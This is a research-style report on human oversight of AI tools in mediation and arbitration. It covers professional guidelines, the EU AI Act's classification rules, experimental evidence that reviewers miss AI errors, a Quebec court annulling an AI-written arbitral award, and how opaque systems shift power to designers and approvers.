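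Live chatbots leave little time for a person to approve messages. Taking a minute to approve each message from Hale and Gratch's AI mediator would have added about seven minutes to a dispute. One mediator could do this for a single conversation, but not for hundreds at once.

Stopping the system requires the least understanding of inference. An overseer who sees that a program keeps misfiling one dialect can switch it off without knowing the cause, but overseers need to notice the problem and have another way of doing the work. Stopping disrupts little while a mediator is still preparing. It disrupts much more halfway through a negotiation, when the team may have to redo weeks of analysis and one side may suspect that the mediator stopped because the results favoured the other. Stopping prevents further harm, including harm that nobody can explain, but the parties will still remember any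 settlement figure they have already seen.

### Professional guidelines

Several organisations have published guidance for mediators since 2025. The International Bar Association, a worldwide association of lawyers, was among the earliest. Its *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) cover possible uses, risks and safeguards, and include a sample statement for telling participants about the use of AI. They apply only to generative AI, not to systems that follow fixed rules. In England and Wales, the Family Mediation Standards Board produced the Family Mediation Council's two-page *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026).

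In April, UMass Amherst (2026) reported that the National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution (NCTDR) in Massachusetts and the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution had released joint guidance for judges, lawyers, arbitrators and mediators. The guidance extends online dispute resolution standards that the two bodies issued in 2022, according to NCTDR's *Cyberweek 2026* (2026). For peace processes, the Finnish mediation organisation CMI lists ten commitments in its *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking*.

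The table places the main advice on the levels of oversight.

| Level of oversight | Advice or commitment |
|---|---|
| Choosing the method | CMI: avoid AI where a simpler approach is more appropriate. NCTDR: go through a checklist before using a tool. Family Mediation Council: fully test new tools first. |
| Setting instructions and parameters | Family Mediation Council: look at all the settings. Singapore Mediation Centre: write neutral instructions and keep the significant ones on file. |
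| Inspecting intermediate results | No specific advice from CMI, the Family Mediation Council or the Singapore Mediation Centre. |
| Checking outputs against the source | Family Mediation Council: check outputs manually. Singapore Mediation Centre: verify every output and every settlement clause. |
| Testing many outputs | No sample sizes or acceptable error rates from the same three organisations. |
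| Approving or refusing | IBA: state that AI outputs are not the final authority. CMI: use AI to support human decisions, not to determine them. |
| Stopping use | CMI: be prepared to discontinue use. Family Mediation Council: after an update, check that the tool is still appropriate. |

Much of this advice concerns a tool's inputs and outputs, where mediators can act. The advice to understand the tool is less clear. The Family Mediation Council tells mediators to research thoroughly how a tool works, then lists questions such as where it stores data, who can see that data and which other programs the tool affects. A careful mediator can answer all of these without learning why the tool wrote a particular sentence. NCTDR's guidance likewise advises practitioners to understand the systems they rely on. Nobody could comply if that included the inference of a large language model. It is more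 useful as advice to learn what the system is for, where it tends to fail and what happens to the data.

Arbitrators have received franker advice on this point. Mondaq's *Setting Standards* describes a guideline in which the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) acknowledges that human oversight suffers when users can't see how AI reached a conclusion. In its *AAAi Standards for AI in ADR*, the American Arbitration Association includes explainability and tells the organisations that administer disputes to design human oversight into their systems. This puts part of the duty on people who can influence the choice of model, which a mediator who rents a finished tool usually can't do.

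The rule in the Singapore Mediation Centre's guide to verify every output is the most demanding, and probably the hardest to follow. If verification includes looking for omissions, a mediator who follows the rule saves little time on long files. The guide doesn't separate omissions from other errors or suggest how to divide the work. It warns that habitually depending on AI can weaken a mediator's reasoning. It also includes a good test for mediators, which is whether they would be comfortable explaining to both parties exactly what they had entered and why. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, shares the copyright, and the guide covers how to instruct a model in much more detail than when not to use one.

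Slaw's column instead bases the level of human checking on the risk of the task. It rates role-play practice as low risk, summaries of anonymised documents as moderate, and settlement ranges and proposals as high. It argues that mediators should use AI-generated proposals only in their private preparation and never present them as neutral or fair. A tool like Adri, which shows its own settlement proposals to the parties, fails that standard. But people with a dispute over a small deposit may have no affordable alternative, and they can vote the proposal down.

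These guidelines are mostly voluntary. In Brazil's courts, however, Resolution 615/2025 prohibits AI systems that hinder human review. According to *The Ethics of the Co-Pilot*, the resolution doesn't apply to private mediation.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains binding rules on oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider has to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to do five things:

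- understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 covers checking, refusing and stopping fairly well, but it doesn't require anyone to trace an output through the model's computation. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must also ensure that its overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues find two gaps in Article 14. Its list omits the system's input, though understanding the input can matter as much as understanding the output. In mediation, a missing page of notes can do as much harm as a bad model. The article also contains little about the overseer's intentions, because the law deals with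 conduct.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. If those figures covered each dialect, the organiser of a consultation wouldn't have to rely on a random sample happening to include speakers of all of them.

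Whether any of this applies to mediation depends on Annex III, point 8(a). It classes AI systems as high-risk if they help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to facts, or if they are "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Recital 61 adds that this covers dispute resolution whose outcomes produce legal effects for the parties. The Act doesn't distinguish between types of dispute resolution, as *Clashing Frameworks* (2025) observes, so it was unclear whether mediation was covered.

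Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count mediation as alternative dispute resolution. Under the draft, mediation would typically still fall outside the high-risk class because its outcome doesn't in itself bind the parties. Arbitration would usually fall inside because an award is enforceable. The draft leaves legal effects to each member state's law.

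Mediation that ends in a signed settlement is hard to classify, because the settlement is often a binding contract and a court can sometimes make it enforceable like a judgment. The words "in itself" seem to separate the mediation from what the parties later do with its result, but a national court might read them differently. Ten arbitration institutions evidently thought that some mediation could count as high-risk. In a draft letter published as Wolters Kluwer's *Joint Cross-Institutional Initiative on the Draft EU Guidelines* (2026), they asked the Commission to exclude bodies that merely administer mediation, even where the outcome has legal effects. The same request appears in the final letter of 23 July, the SCC Arbitration Institute's *Joint Letter Arbitration Institutions EU AI Act Consultation* (2026). Processes in which the mediator becomes the arbitrator if the talks fail would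 probably count as high-risk too, at least for tools that help with the final decision.

Even in a process with legal effects, the class covers only some tools. The draft's examples include systems that write a draft decision, or that select precedents and suggest how to apply them. They exclude systems that transcribe speech, or that search a large file and produce a chronology. The class also excludes tools that the parties and their lawyers use for themselves. A chronology from MAIA would therefore be easy to classify, but its suggested options for settlement would be harder.

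Under this test, whether a tool is high-risk depends on the legal force of the outcome, not on how much the AI contributed to it. A tool that helps an arbitrator apply the law to a $500 deposit dispute could be high-risk, while one that drafts an entire divorce settlement for a mediator probably isn't. The difference is that the couple can refuse to sign the settlement, though this protects them only if they can tell when the draft is bad for them.

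The guidelines aren't final. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission must publish its guidelines on classification by the beginning of August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). The EU postponed the duties for systems in Annex III, including those in Articles 13 and 14, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

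Some other duties apply whatever the risk class. Organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of it, though since the 2026 amendments they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Under Article 50, which has applied generally since 2 August 2026, providers must ensure that people who deal directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless this is obvious. A company that sold a mediation chatbot in the EU would therefore risk breaching Article 50 if it copied Bergen and Kraus's instruction not to mention being an AI unless somebody asked.

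## How well people check AI outputs

Nearly all the guidance for mediators relies on somebody checking the AI's output, which protects the parties only if that person notices the mistakes. Researchers have hardly tested this with mediators. Tests with doctors and people doing many other kinds of work have had fairly discouraging results.

### Doubts about human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Such a policy can do harm by creating a false sense of security, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the official who was supposed to catch its mistakes. Green would require agencies to show beforehand that their planned form of oversight works.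 By that standard, a mediation centre that promises human review of every AI summary should first test whether its reviewers find errors. Green's argument has had limited effect on American policy. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) observes that a human in the loop is still becoming the default safeguard there.

A human check might still be worthwhile if a person and a machine did better together than either did alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they used a measure called Hedges' g, which apart from a small correction is

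g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation.

People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer with 69%. With photographs of birds, people were more accurate than the AI, 81% against 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

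Few of those experiments involved generative AI. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis* covering 420 papers on generative AI, which AI agents had found and read. As before, people working with AI scored higher than people alone (by 0.53) but lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't measure the AI's performance alone.

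This doesn't justify leaving the mediator out, because there is little evidence that an AI alone understands parties better than a trained mediator does, and the parties may want a person in charge even if it does. The bird experiment is the more encouraging comparison for mediators, since a mediator who has spent hours with a party should often know better than the model what that party meant. But the averages don't show how many of the AI's mistakes people caught.

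### Experiments with AI-written text

PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues with 20 primary care doctors from one American hospital system. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors.

The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors properly, yet 75% considered the drafts safe. They were checking short texts in their own field, and the mistakes could have harmed a patient.

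People seem to do somewhat better when they check a summary against its source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of the omissions, and treats that figure as an optimistic upper bound. The paper also notes that the doctors in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as wrong statements. That result probably depends on the length of the source, since a doctor can reread a patient's message in a few seconds.

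In law, the evidence comes mainly from mistakes that people missed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and the number was growing every year despite court penalties. We can't calculate a failure rate from this count, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing, but it shows that many people file documents without making even a simple check.

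Subtler mistakes are harder to catch. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) worried more about misleading summaries than about obvious citation errors. One described legal research tools that cite a real case for a principle that isn't in it. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) gives a similar example from sworn witness testimony. A summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy, but the transcript supports only the amount, not the kind of policy. A reader who searched the transcript for "$10 million" would find it and might well stop checking.

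### Automation bias, lack of time and missing standards

A reviewer may miss a mistake because of automation bias, lack of time, or having nothing to compare the output with. These causes need different remedies. More time won't help a reviewer who has already decided to trust the machine. Even a sceptical reviewer with plenty of time can't verify a guess about a party's lowest acceptable offer if there is nothing to check it against.

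*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains, in a review of earlier research, that automation bias produces two kinds of error. People follow wrong advice, or they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

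| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the image and the training to read it, so the lack of a standard can't explain most of this drop. The table overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because its higher figures include the benefit of correct ones. Even so, the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the AI was wrong. A mediator whose AI tool has produced ten good summaries in a row is in much the same position as these radiologists were after the first ten mammograms.

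The evidence on time is more indirect. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases, according to the Ford School (2025). Farzi and colleagues point out that a single deposition can run to hundreds of pages, and that lawyers currently check summaries against it without software to help. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), researchers who studied 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors report that editing an AI draft may take longer than writing the reply. When editing takes longer, a busy reviewer will be tempted to approve the draft as it is.

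Even experts with plenty of time may disagree about what counts as a mistake. In *OmitEHR* (2026), a program listed the ten most likely omissions in each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and two doctors independently judged whether each one mattered. Of the 250 listed omissions, 141 mattered to at least one doctor, but only about half of those (71) mattered to both. Two parties in a dispute would presumably agree even less about what a fair summary must include.

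Scores are even harder to check because, as Barot notes, a person would usually have to redo the inference behind a number to judge whether it is right. Barot describes a 1999 experiment by Goodwin and Fildes in which people mostly ignored reliable marketing forecasts and made them worse when they tried to improve them. Without a standard to check against, people can therefore trust a score too little as well as too much. A mediator might reject a sound estimate of a settlement range just because it looks too low, and would have no way of discovering the mistake.

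### Remedies

The evidence on explanations is mixed. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, but the researchers call this analysis exploratory and don't claim that the explanations caused the improvement. *Trusting the Tool* describes experiments in which explanations made people rely too much on AI. In other experiments it describes, explanations reduced over-reliance because checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone.

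Part of the conflict may come from what the studies measure. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and a person in 75%. An explanation that persuades the person to accept everything raises the score from 75% to 90%, even though the person catches none of the AI's mistakes. For oversight, an explanation is useful if it makes a mistake easier to find, as a citation like "page 212, line 4" does. A paragraph about why the party probably has flexible priorities may just make the output more convincing, particularly if it doesn't reflect how the AI actually reached that output.

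Checking a summary can still take a lot of work if it gives only page references. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) presents a display that groups the source documents by topic and links them to the statements in a summary. In a user study, people checked summaries more accurately and faster with it than with a plain layout. Farzi and colleagues have built a prototype for depositions that lists the facts in the transcript and marks which ones the summary leaves out, but they haven't tested it on users. They cite an earlier study in which highlighting the source text shortened editing time for legal experts and increased their trust, though greater trust is an improvement only if the text being edited is reliable.

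Better evidence supports having people form their own view first. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on an AI's wrong answers if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. However, this means doing the work twice. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people making judgments with an AI's help, concludes that it is hard to usefully support someone who sees the output of a system that is usually but not always right.

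Fox and colleagues offer a variation that needs fewer resources, though they tested it on AI checkers, not people. They built 500 pairs of medical notes, each pair identical except for one error, and asked AI models to score the notes against the transcript of the consultation. The models scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would get 50%. Rewording the question "is anything missing?" didn't make the models usable. They improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the two best methods caught only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% and 6.2% of the notes without errors.

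A mediator could use the same method by writing down each party's conditions and deadlines before opening the AI's summary, then ticking off those the summary includes. This might take ten minutes for a two-hour meeting. The list also gives the mediator a standard for checking the summary, and the parties could agree in advance on what belongs on it. Barot describes another remedy, which is to train people on selected examples of where a system tends to succeed and fail. In experiments with questions about short texts, people trained this way became better at deciding when to leave the answer to the AI.

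A second reviewer looks promising in theory. If one person catches 30% of the errors and another independently catches 30%, together they catch

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%.

Two reviewers don't catch errors independently, because a well-disguised error is likely to fool both. The second may also check less carefully after learning that the first has approved the text. The two doctors in *OmitEHR* identified an average of 106 meaningful omissions each and 141 between them, so adding a second doctor increased the number identified by about a third. But they were judging a list prepared by a program, which is easier than searching for omissions themselves. Somebody would also still have to settle the 70 cases on which they disagreed.

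An AI can also act as the second reviewer. Liu and colleagues had models look for false citations in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55%, which implies that around six in ten warnings were false. Newer models probably do better. Even at that rate the tool is useful, because a lawyer can dismiss a false warning by looking up the citation. To check a warning that a summary has misjudged a party's priorities, a mediator would have to go back to the party.

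### ARIHQ v Santé Québec

In a Canadian arbitration, a check eventually caught the mistake (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, Quebec Superior Court, 2026). Osman, a residential care provider in Montreal, claimed about C$1.2 million from the public health authority for a period when it had places ready but received no payment. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. An agreement between the health ministry and ARIHQ, the providers' association, allowed 90 days to give written notice of a dispute, but ARIHQ gave notice in August 2024. An arbitrator, chosen from a list of ten, held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late.

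The arbitrator cited an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award to support the view that such deadlines are valid. Nobody could find the article. The reference numbers given for the three court decisions each led to an unrelated case. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the arbitral award didn't exist, and a real decision with a similar number concerned a deadline set by law, not by contract. The arbitrator's own reasoning relied only on these five authorities. The others in the document appeared in its summary of the parties' arguments.

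Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award. Under Quebec law, a court can annul an award only on a short list of grounds and can't review whether the arbitrator was right, so even a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" award stands. The health authority pointed out that the use of AI isn't one of those grounds. Judge Martin Sheehan still annulled the award on 22 April 2026, because the arbitrator hadn't followed the procedure the parties had agreed on. They were entitled to a decision by the person they had chosen. Sheehan added that writing out the reasons is part of deciding, since people often discover only then that their first impression was wrong.

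The authority also argued that, without hearing an expert, the court couldn't conclude that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan needed only to find it more likely than not, and inferred from the invented references that the arbitrator had handed the decision to AI and failed to check the result. The parties had to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. Sheehan noted that a case with minimal use of AI, or with a false reference on a minor point, might end differently. Gowling WLG, a law firm, emphasises that every legal source in the arbitrator's analysis was either invented or irrelevant. If four cases had been real and one false, the inference would have been much weaker. No state court seems to have previously annulled an award written by AI, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

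The arbitrator may even have reached the right result, since Sheehan mentions a real decision in which Quebec's Court of Appeal upheld a similar notice requirement. The award failed because of how the arbitrator had arrived at it. This was discovered only because anyone can look up a citation, even if nobody explains or identifies the model. But the person responsible for checking the text had missed all five, and the discovery depended on a losing party that had reason to read the footnotes because about a million dollars was at stake.

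### Mediated settlements

A mediator's AI-written summary can be just as wrong but contain nothing that anyone could look up. Suppose it wrongly states that a supplier cares most about quick payment and would accept a lower price in return. The supplier could correct this immediately, but may never see it if the mediator uses the summary only to prepare. The buyer can't check it, because the supplier spoke to the mediator in confidence. If the mediator steers the talks towards a lower price and the two sides settle, the agreement will contain a price and a payment date, but no reasoning that a court could examine.

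The ground that succeeded in Quebec doesn't transfer easily to mediation. Parties to an arbitration are entitled to the judgment of the person they appointed, but parties to a mediation decide for themselves, so the mediator has no decision to delegate. Consent would weaken the argument further. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* suggests that parties who agree to let an AI decide will have very little room to challenge the award on that ground, and the same probably applies to parties who sign a statement accepting the mediator's use of AI.

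A party who regrets a mediated settlement usually has to challenge it as a contract. The grounds vary by country, but typically include fraud, duress, incapacity and some kinds of mistake. Quebec's Civil Code excludes mistakes of law as a ground for annulling a settlement, so a party there who gave up a good claim after hearing about a precedent invented by an AI would probably need another ground.

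The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a UN treaty on international commercial settlements in force since 2020, comes closer to covering the mediator's use of AI. A court may refuse to enforce a settlement if the mediator seriously breached the applicable standards or hid circumstances that raise justifiable doubts about the mediator's impartiality, but only if the party wouldn't otherwise have signed. Passing on an unchecked AI summary might count as a serious breach, especially where a professional body tells its members to verify every output. The party would still have to prove what the summary contained and how it affected the decision to sign, and confidentiality rules can keep both the summary and the private meetings out of evidence. The treaty also excludes consumer, family and employment disputes.

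### How far the findings apply to mediation

The medical experiments are the closest match for summaries, because a doctor's note and a mediator's note both condense a conversation that somebody can compare with a record. The general finding that competent people miss many errors in fluent text very likely applies to mediators, though the percentages may differ. A mediator who led the meeting remembers it, which should help with checking a summary written the same day, but not with a 1,100-page file. On the other hand, 4 of the 18 drafts in Biro's experiment and 12 of the last 40 suggestions in Dratsch's contained errors. A good tool makes fewer mistakes than that, and people who rarely see errors tend to stop looking for them.

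The legal evidence applies best where mediation most resembles litigation, such as when a mediator quotes a precedent or drafts a clause that has to match a statute. It applies poorly to outputs about interests and priorities, where there is no public database to consult and often no opponent who can see the text. Most of the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024 resemble mediation even less. About 85% of their comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options, so researchers could count right answers, which is impossible for a settlement proposal that depends on what the parties want.

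Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on oversight also concentrates on the professional who uses the system rather than the people it affects. This matters more in mediation than in medicine, because the parties can check what is written about them and have a reason to read carefully. But they may be exhausted, unrepresented or reluctant to contradict the mediator, and it is unknown how many errors they would catch.

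A fairly inexpensive study could test how well mediators catch errors in AI summaries of their own sessions. Twenty mediators could each hold a role-played session, then review an AI summary of it containing four planted errors, such as a softened deadline or a missing condition. The role-players could review the same summary separately. Each group would have 80 chances to catch an error, about the same as in Biro's experiment. If the mediators caught 30%, the margin of error would be roughly ten percentage points, or somewhat more because each mediator would make several of the judgments.

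## How opacity gives power to designers and approvers

People who miss mistakes in an AI system's output will probably also miss the ways in which somebody else's choices shaped it. Hirblinger suggests that power may gather with those who design opaque systems and approve their outputs, but doesn't set out the argument step by step. It seems to need five premises:

- The parties or the mediator act on the system's outputs.
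- They can't assess the inference behind those outputs.
- Design choices change the outputs in ways that matter to the parties.
- A few people make those choices and decide which outputs pass.
- Nobody else can effectively contest what those people do.

Power here means the ability to move an outcome in a chosen direction. Influence is weaker, because a person's choice can change an outcome in ways they didn't foresee or want. The five premises hold to different degrees, and all of them can hold for one output while some fail for another in the same mediation.

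### Acting on outputs

An output gives people power only if someone uses it. The charts from the Yemen project probably gave their designers very little power, because the talks stopped before the mediators could try the charts in a session. A chatbot like Adri gives its designers far more, because its settlement proposals go straight to the parties for a vote.

Some people can ignore an AI system's output without losing much. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes groups of senior and junior members in which an AI system supported the juniors. In one version, it reworded objections that juniors had sent privately and posted them to the group. The juniors wrote more, but they felt less influential and less safe speaking up, and the seniors often discounted the AI's messages. Similarly, in a peace process, an armed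 group that holds territory could dismiss an AI summary that a displaced community depends on to be heard.

For now, people can't assess how large language models reach their outputs, but this matters mainly when nobody can check the output against a source, such as a choice of three options out of thirty.

### Evidence that design choices matter

Changing a model's instructions can change its estimate of how common an opinion is. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) used a model called Mistral to label texts by their stance on abortion. Mistral labelled 37.1% of the texts as against abortion when the instructions emphasised safety, and 53.9% when they told it to reason step by step. The true figure, according to the reference labels, was 67.5%. Both sets of instructions were reasonable. A mediator who used such a method to find out how many villagers oppose a ceasefire line could see a minority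 or a majority, depending on a few words in the instructions that the mediator may never have read.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how far somebody could exploit this. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several wordings of the instructions, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing than another's. At least one combination of model and wording produced a statistically significant difference in 94.4% of cases where there was no real one, and at least one reversed the difference in 68.3% of cases where there was a real one. Even people who weren't trying to mislead anyone would have reached a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models tested. Newer models may do better, but the study found that even highly accurate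 models could lead to wrong conclusions.

AI summaries of public opinion tend to cover minority views less well. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers had language models summarise 1,000 opinions on American tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. Opinions from people who thought most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower than the others on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. In a second test, opinions that a program identified as unusual in content scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower. Randomly chosen groups of the same relative size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gap.

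These gaps are modest, and the scores come from another model, whose ratings correlated with people's at about 0.48. Every model's summaries favoured the majority, so a designer couldn't have removed the bias just by switching models. The results are better evidence that AI summaries are slanted than that designers can choose the direction of the slant. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for research into how to represent diverse views without creating a false consensus.

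The best evidence that an AI system can change what a group decides comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with real money. Groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide a donation among three charities. The main comparison involved 675 people. Each group had one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI that looked for problems such as premature agreement.

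The AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they changed how the money was divided. The Global Fund for Women's share was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising AI than with no facilitator, and 5.5 points lower with the other AI. An equal split would give each charity 33.3%. Judging from the transcripts, the AI often restated one participant's unusual proposal, which made it seem more legitimate. Participants preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, although they didn't take a more equal number of turns.

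Parisi and colleagues call their analysis of individual charities exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators gave them 18 chances to find a difference, but the reported probability of getting such a result by luck was below 0.001, and it stays below 0.02 even when multiplied by 18. The experiment had no human facilitator, so it can't show whether a person would have shifted the money as much.

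A larger experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), found no such effect. It tested 1,475 people in 281 groups whose members each held different information about which city should host a sporting event. An AI facilitator got them to share more of that information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly changed the final decision. The tasks may explain the difference, because a nudge of a few percentage points changes a budget but may not be enough to make a group choose another city. If so, mediators should worry more about AI influence on amounts, dates and percentages than on whether the parties settle.

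People can contest this kind of influence only if they notice it. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that a few AI agents in a group helped people agree sooner without changing what they agreed on. But a high proportion of agents could change the result, and an outsider might not be able to tell it from a consensus people reached alone. To notice the influence in the charity experiment, a group would have needed to know how similar groups divided the money without an AI. The parties to a dispute can't make that comparison, because their dispute happens only once.

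### Vendors, designers, mediators and approvers

This section distinguishes four roles, although one person or company may hold several. The vendor trains the general-purpose model, and the pipeline designer builds a mediation tool on it.

| Role | Main choices | What they often don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How to train the model and when to update it | Anything about the dispute |
| Pipeline designer | Which model, instructions and settings to use | How the vendor's training will affect a particular output |
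| Mediator | What to enter, what to ask for and how to present the result | The tool's built-in instructions |
| Approver | Whether anyone may use the output | What the system would have produced with other settings |

Vendors have the widest reach, because one decision about training affects every tool that uses the model. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) used 20 business dilemmas to measure how far users can change a model's recommendations after the vendor has trained it. In one dilemma, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing or stop to find the source. Park first asked each model for a recommendation without added pressure, 50 times per dilemma. Park then added a sentence or two about shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, and counted how often the majority recommendation changed from the more cautious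 option to the less cautious one.

Park compared two versions of Llama, an open model, from before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and respect certain values. The earlier version reversed its recommendation in 20 of 30 cases, and the later one in 5 of 57. A small commercial model from OpenAI reversed its recommendation in 15 of 60 cases, and one from Anthropic in 1 of 60. It matters to mediators that somebody else decided in advance how firmly the model would hold its position, even if many people would be glad that it refuses to trade food safety for profit.

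The training also changed which group the model ranked first. When Park asked the two versions of Llama to rank five groups with a stake in a business decision, the earlier version put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%. After the training, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers 42%. In a dispute between a company and its customers, the ranking a mediator started with would depend on which version they used, and they might never learn that the other version existed.

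Park concludes that better instructions can't solve this problem, but the experiments don't establish that. The added sentences were deliberately simple, so the results show only that the model's defaults are hard to change, and other instructions might still change them. The pipeline designer still has considerable influence, as Bergen and Kraus found when they rewrote their chatbot's instructions.

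### The uninformed approver

An approver whose consent is required can still have little control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a subordinate proposes a project and a superior can always overrule the proposal. A superior who knows what each project would bring picks the best one, but one who doesn't know accepts the proposal, because a blind choice could be much worse.

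Let E be the probability that the superior is informed and e the probability that the subordinate is. The superior's best project is worth B, and the subordinate's favourite is worth a fraction α of that to the superior on average. Leaving out the effort of gathering information, the superior can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Suppose a mediator has the time and knowledge to judge 20% of proposals, the colleague who drafts them is well informed in 90% of cases, and α is 0.6. The mediator's own preference prevails in 20% of cases. The colleague's proposal passes without effective scrutiny in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and in the other 8% neither knows enough to act. If the best result is worth 100 points, the mediator can expect 20 + (72 × 0.6) = 63.2 points by approving the proposals they can't judge, against 20 by refusing them. Approving is therefore sensible, but it gives the colleague real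 authority in most cases, even though the mediator has the right to decide every one.

The result depends on two assumptions. The superior's and subordinate's interests must overlap enough that the subordinate's preferred option has some value to the superior, and some options must be so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The second assumption fits mediation quite well, since a badly chosen proposal can end the talks. The first is less certain, because a vendor may want satisfied customers and quick settlements while a mediator wants terms that will last.

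Too much work and too little time both reduce E, which shifts real authority to the subordinate. If the mediator in the example could judge half the proposals, the colleague's share would fall from 72% to 45%. Aghion and Tirole observe that thesis jury members who first get involved when the thesis is finished usually have to accept it. An approver who first opens the file when the AI's draft is ready has the same difficulty. Aghion and Tirole also show that a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the superior's does better by withholding information that would help the superior decide. A vendor in that position has a reason to keep the tool opaque.

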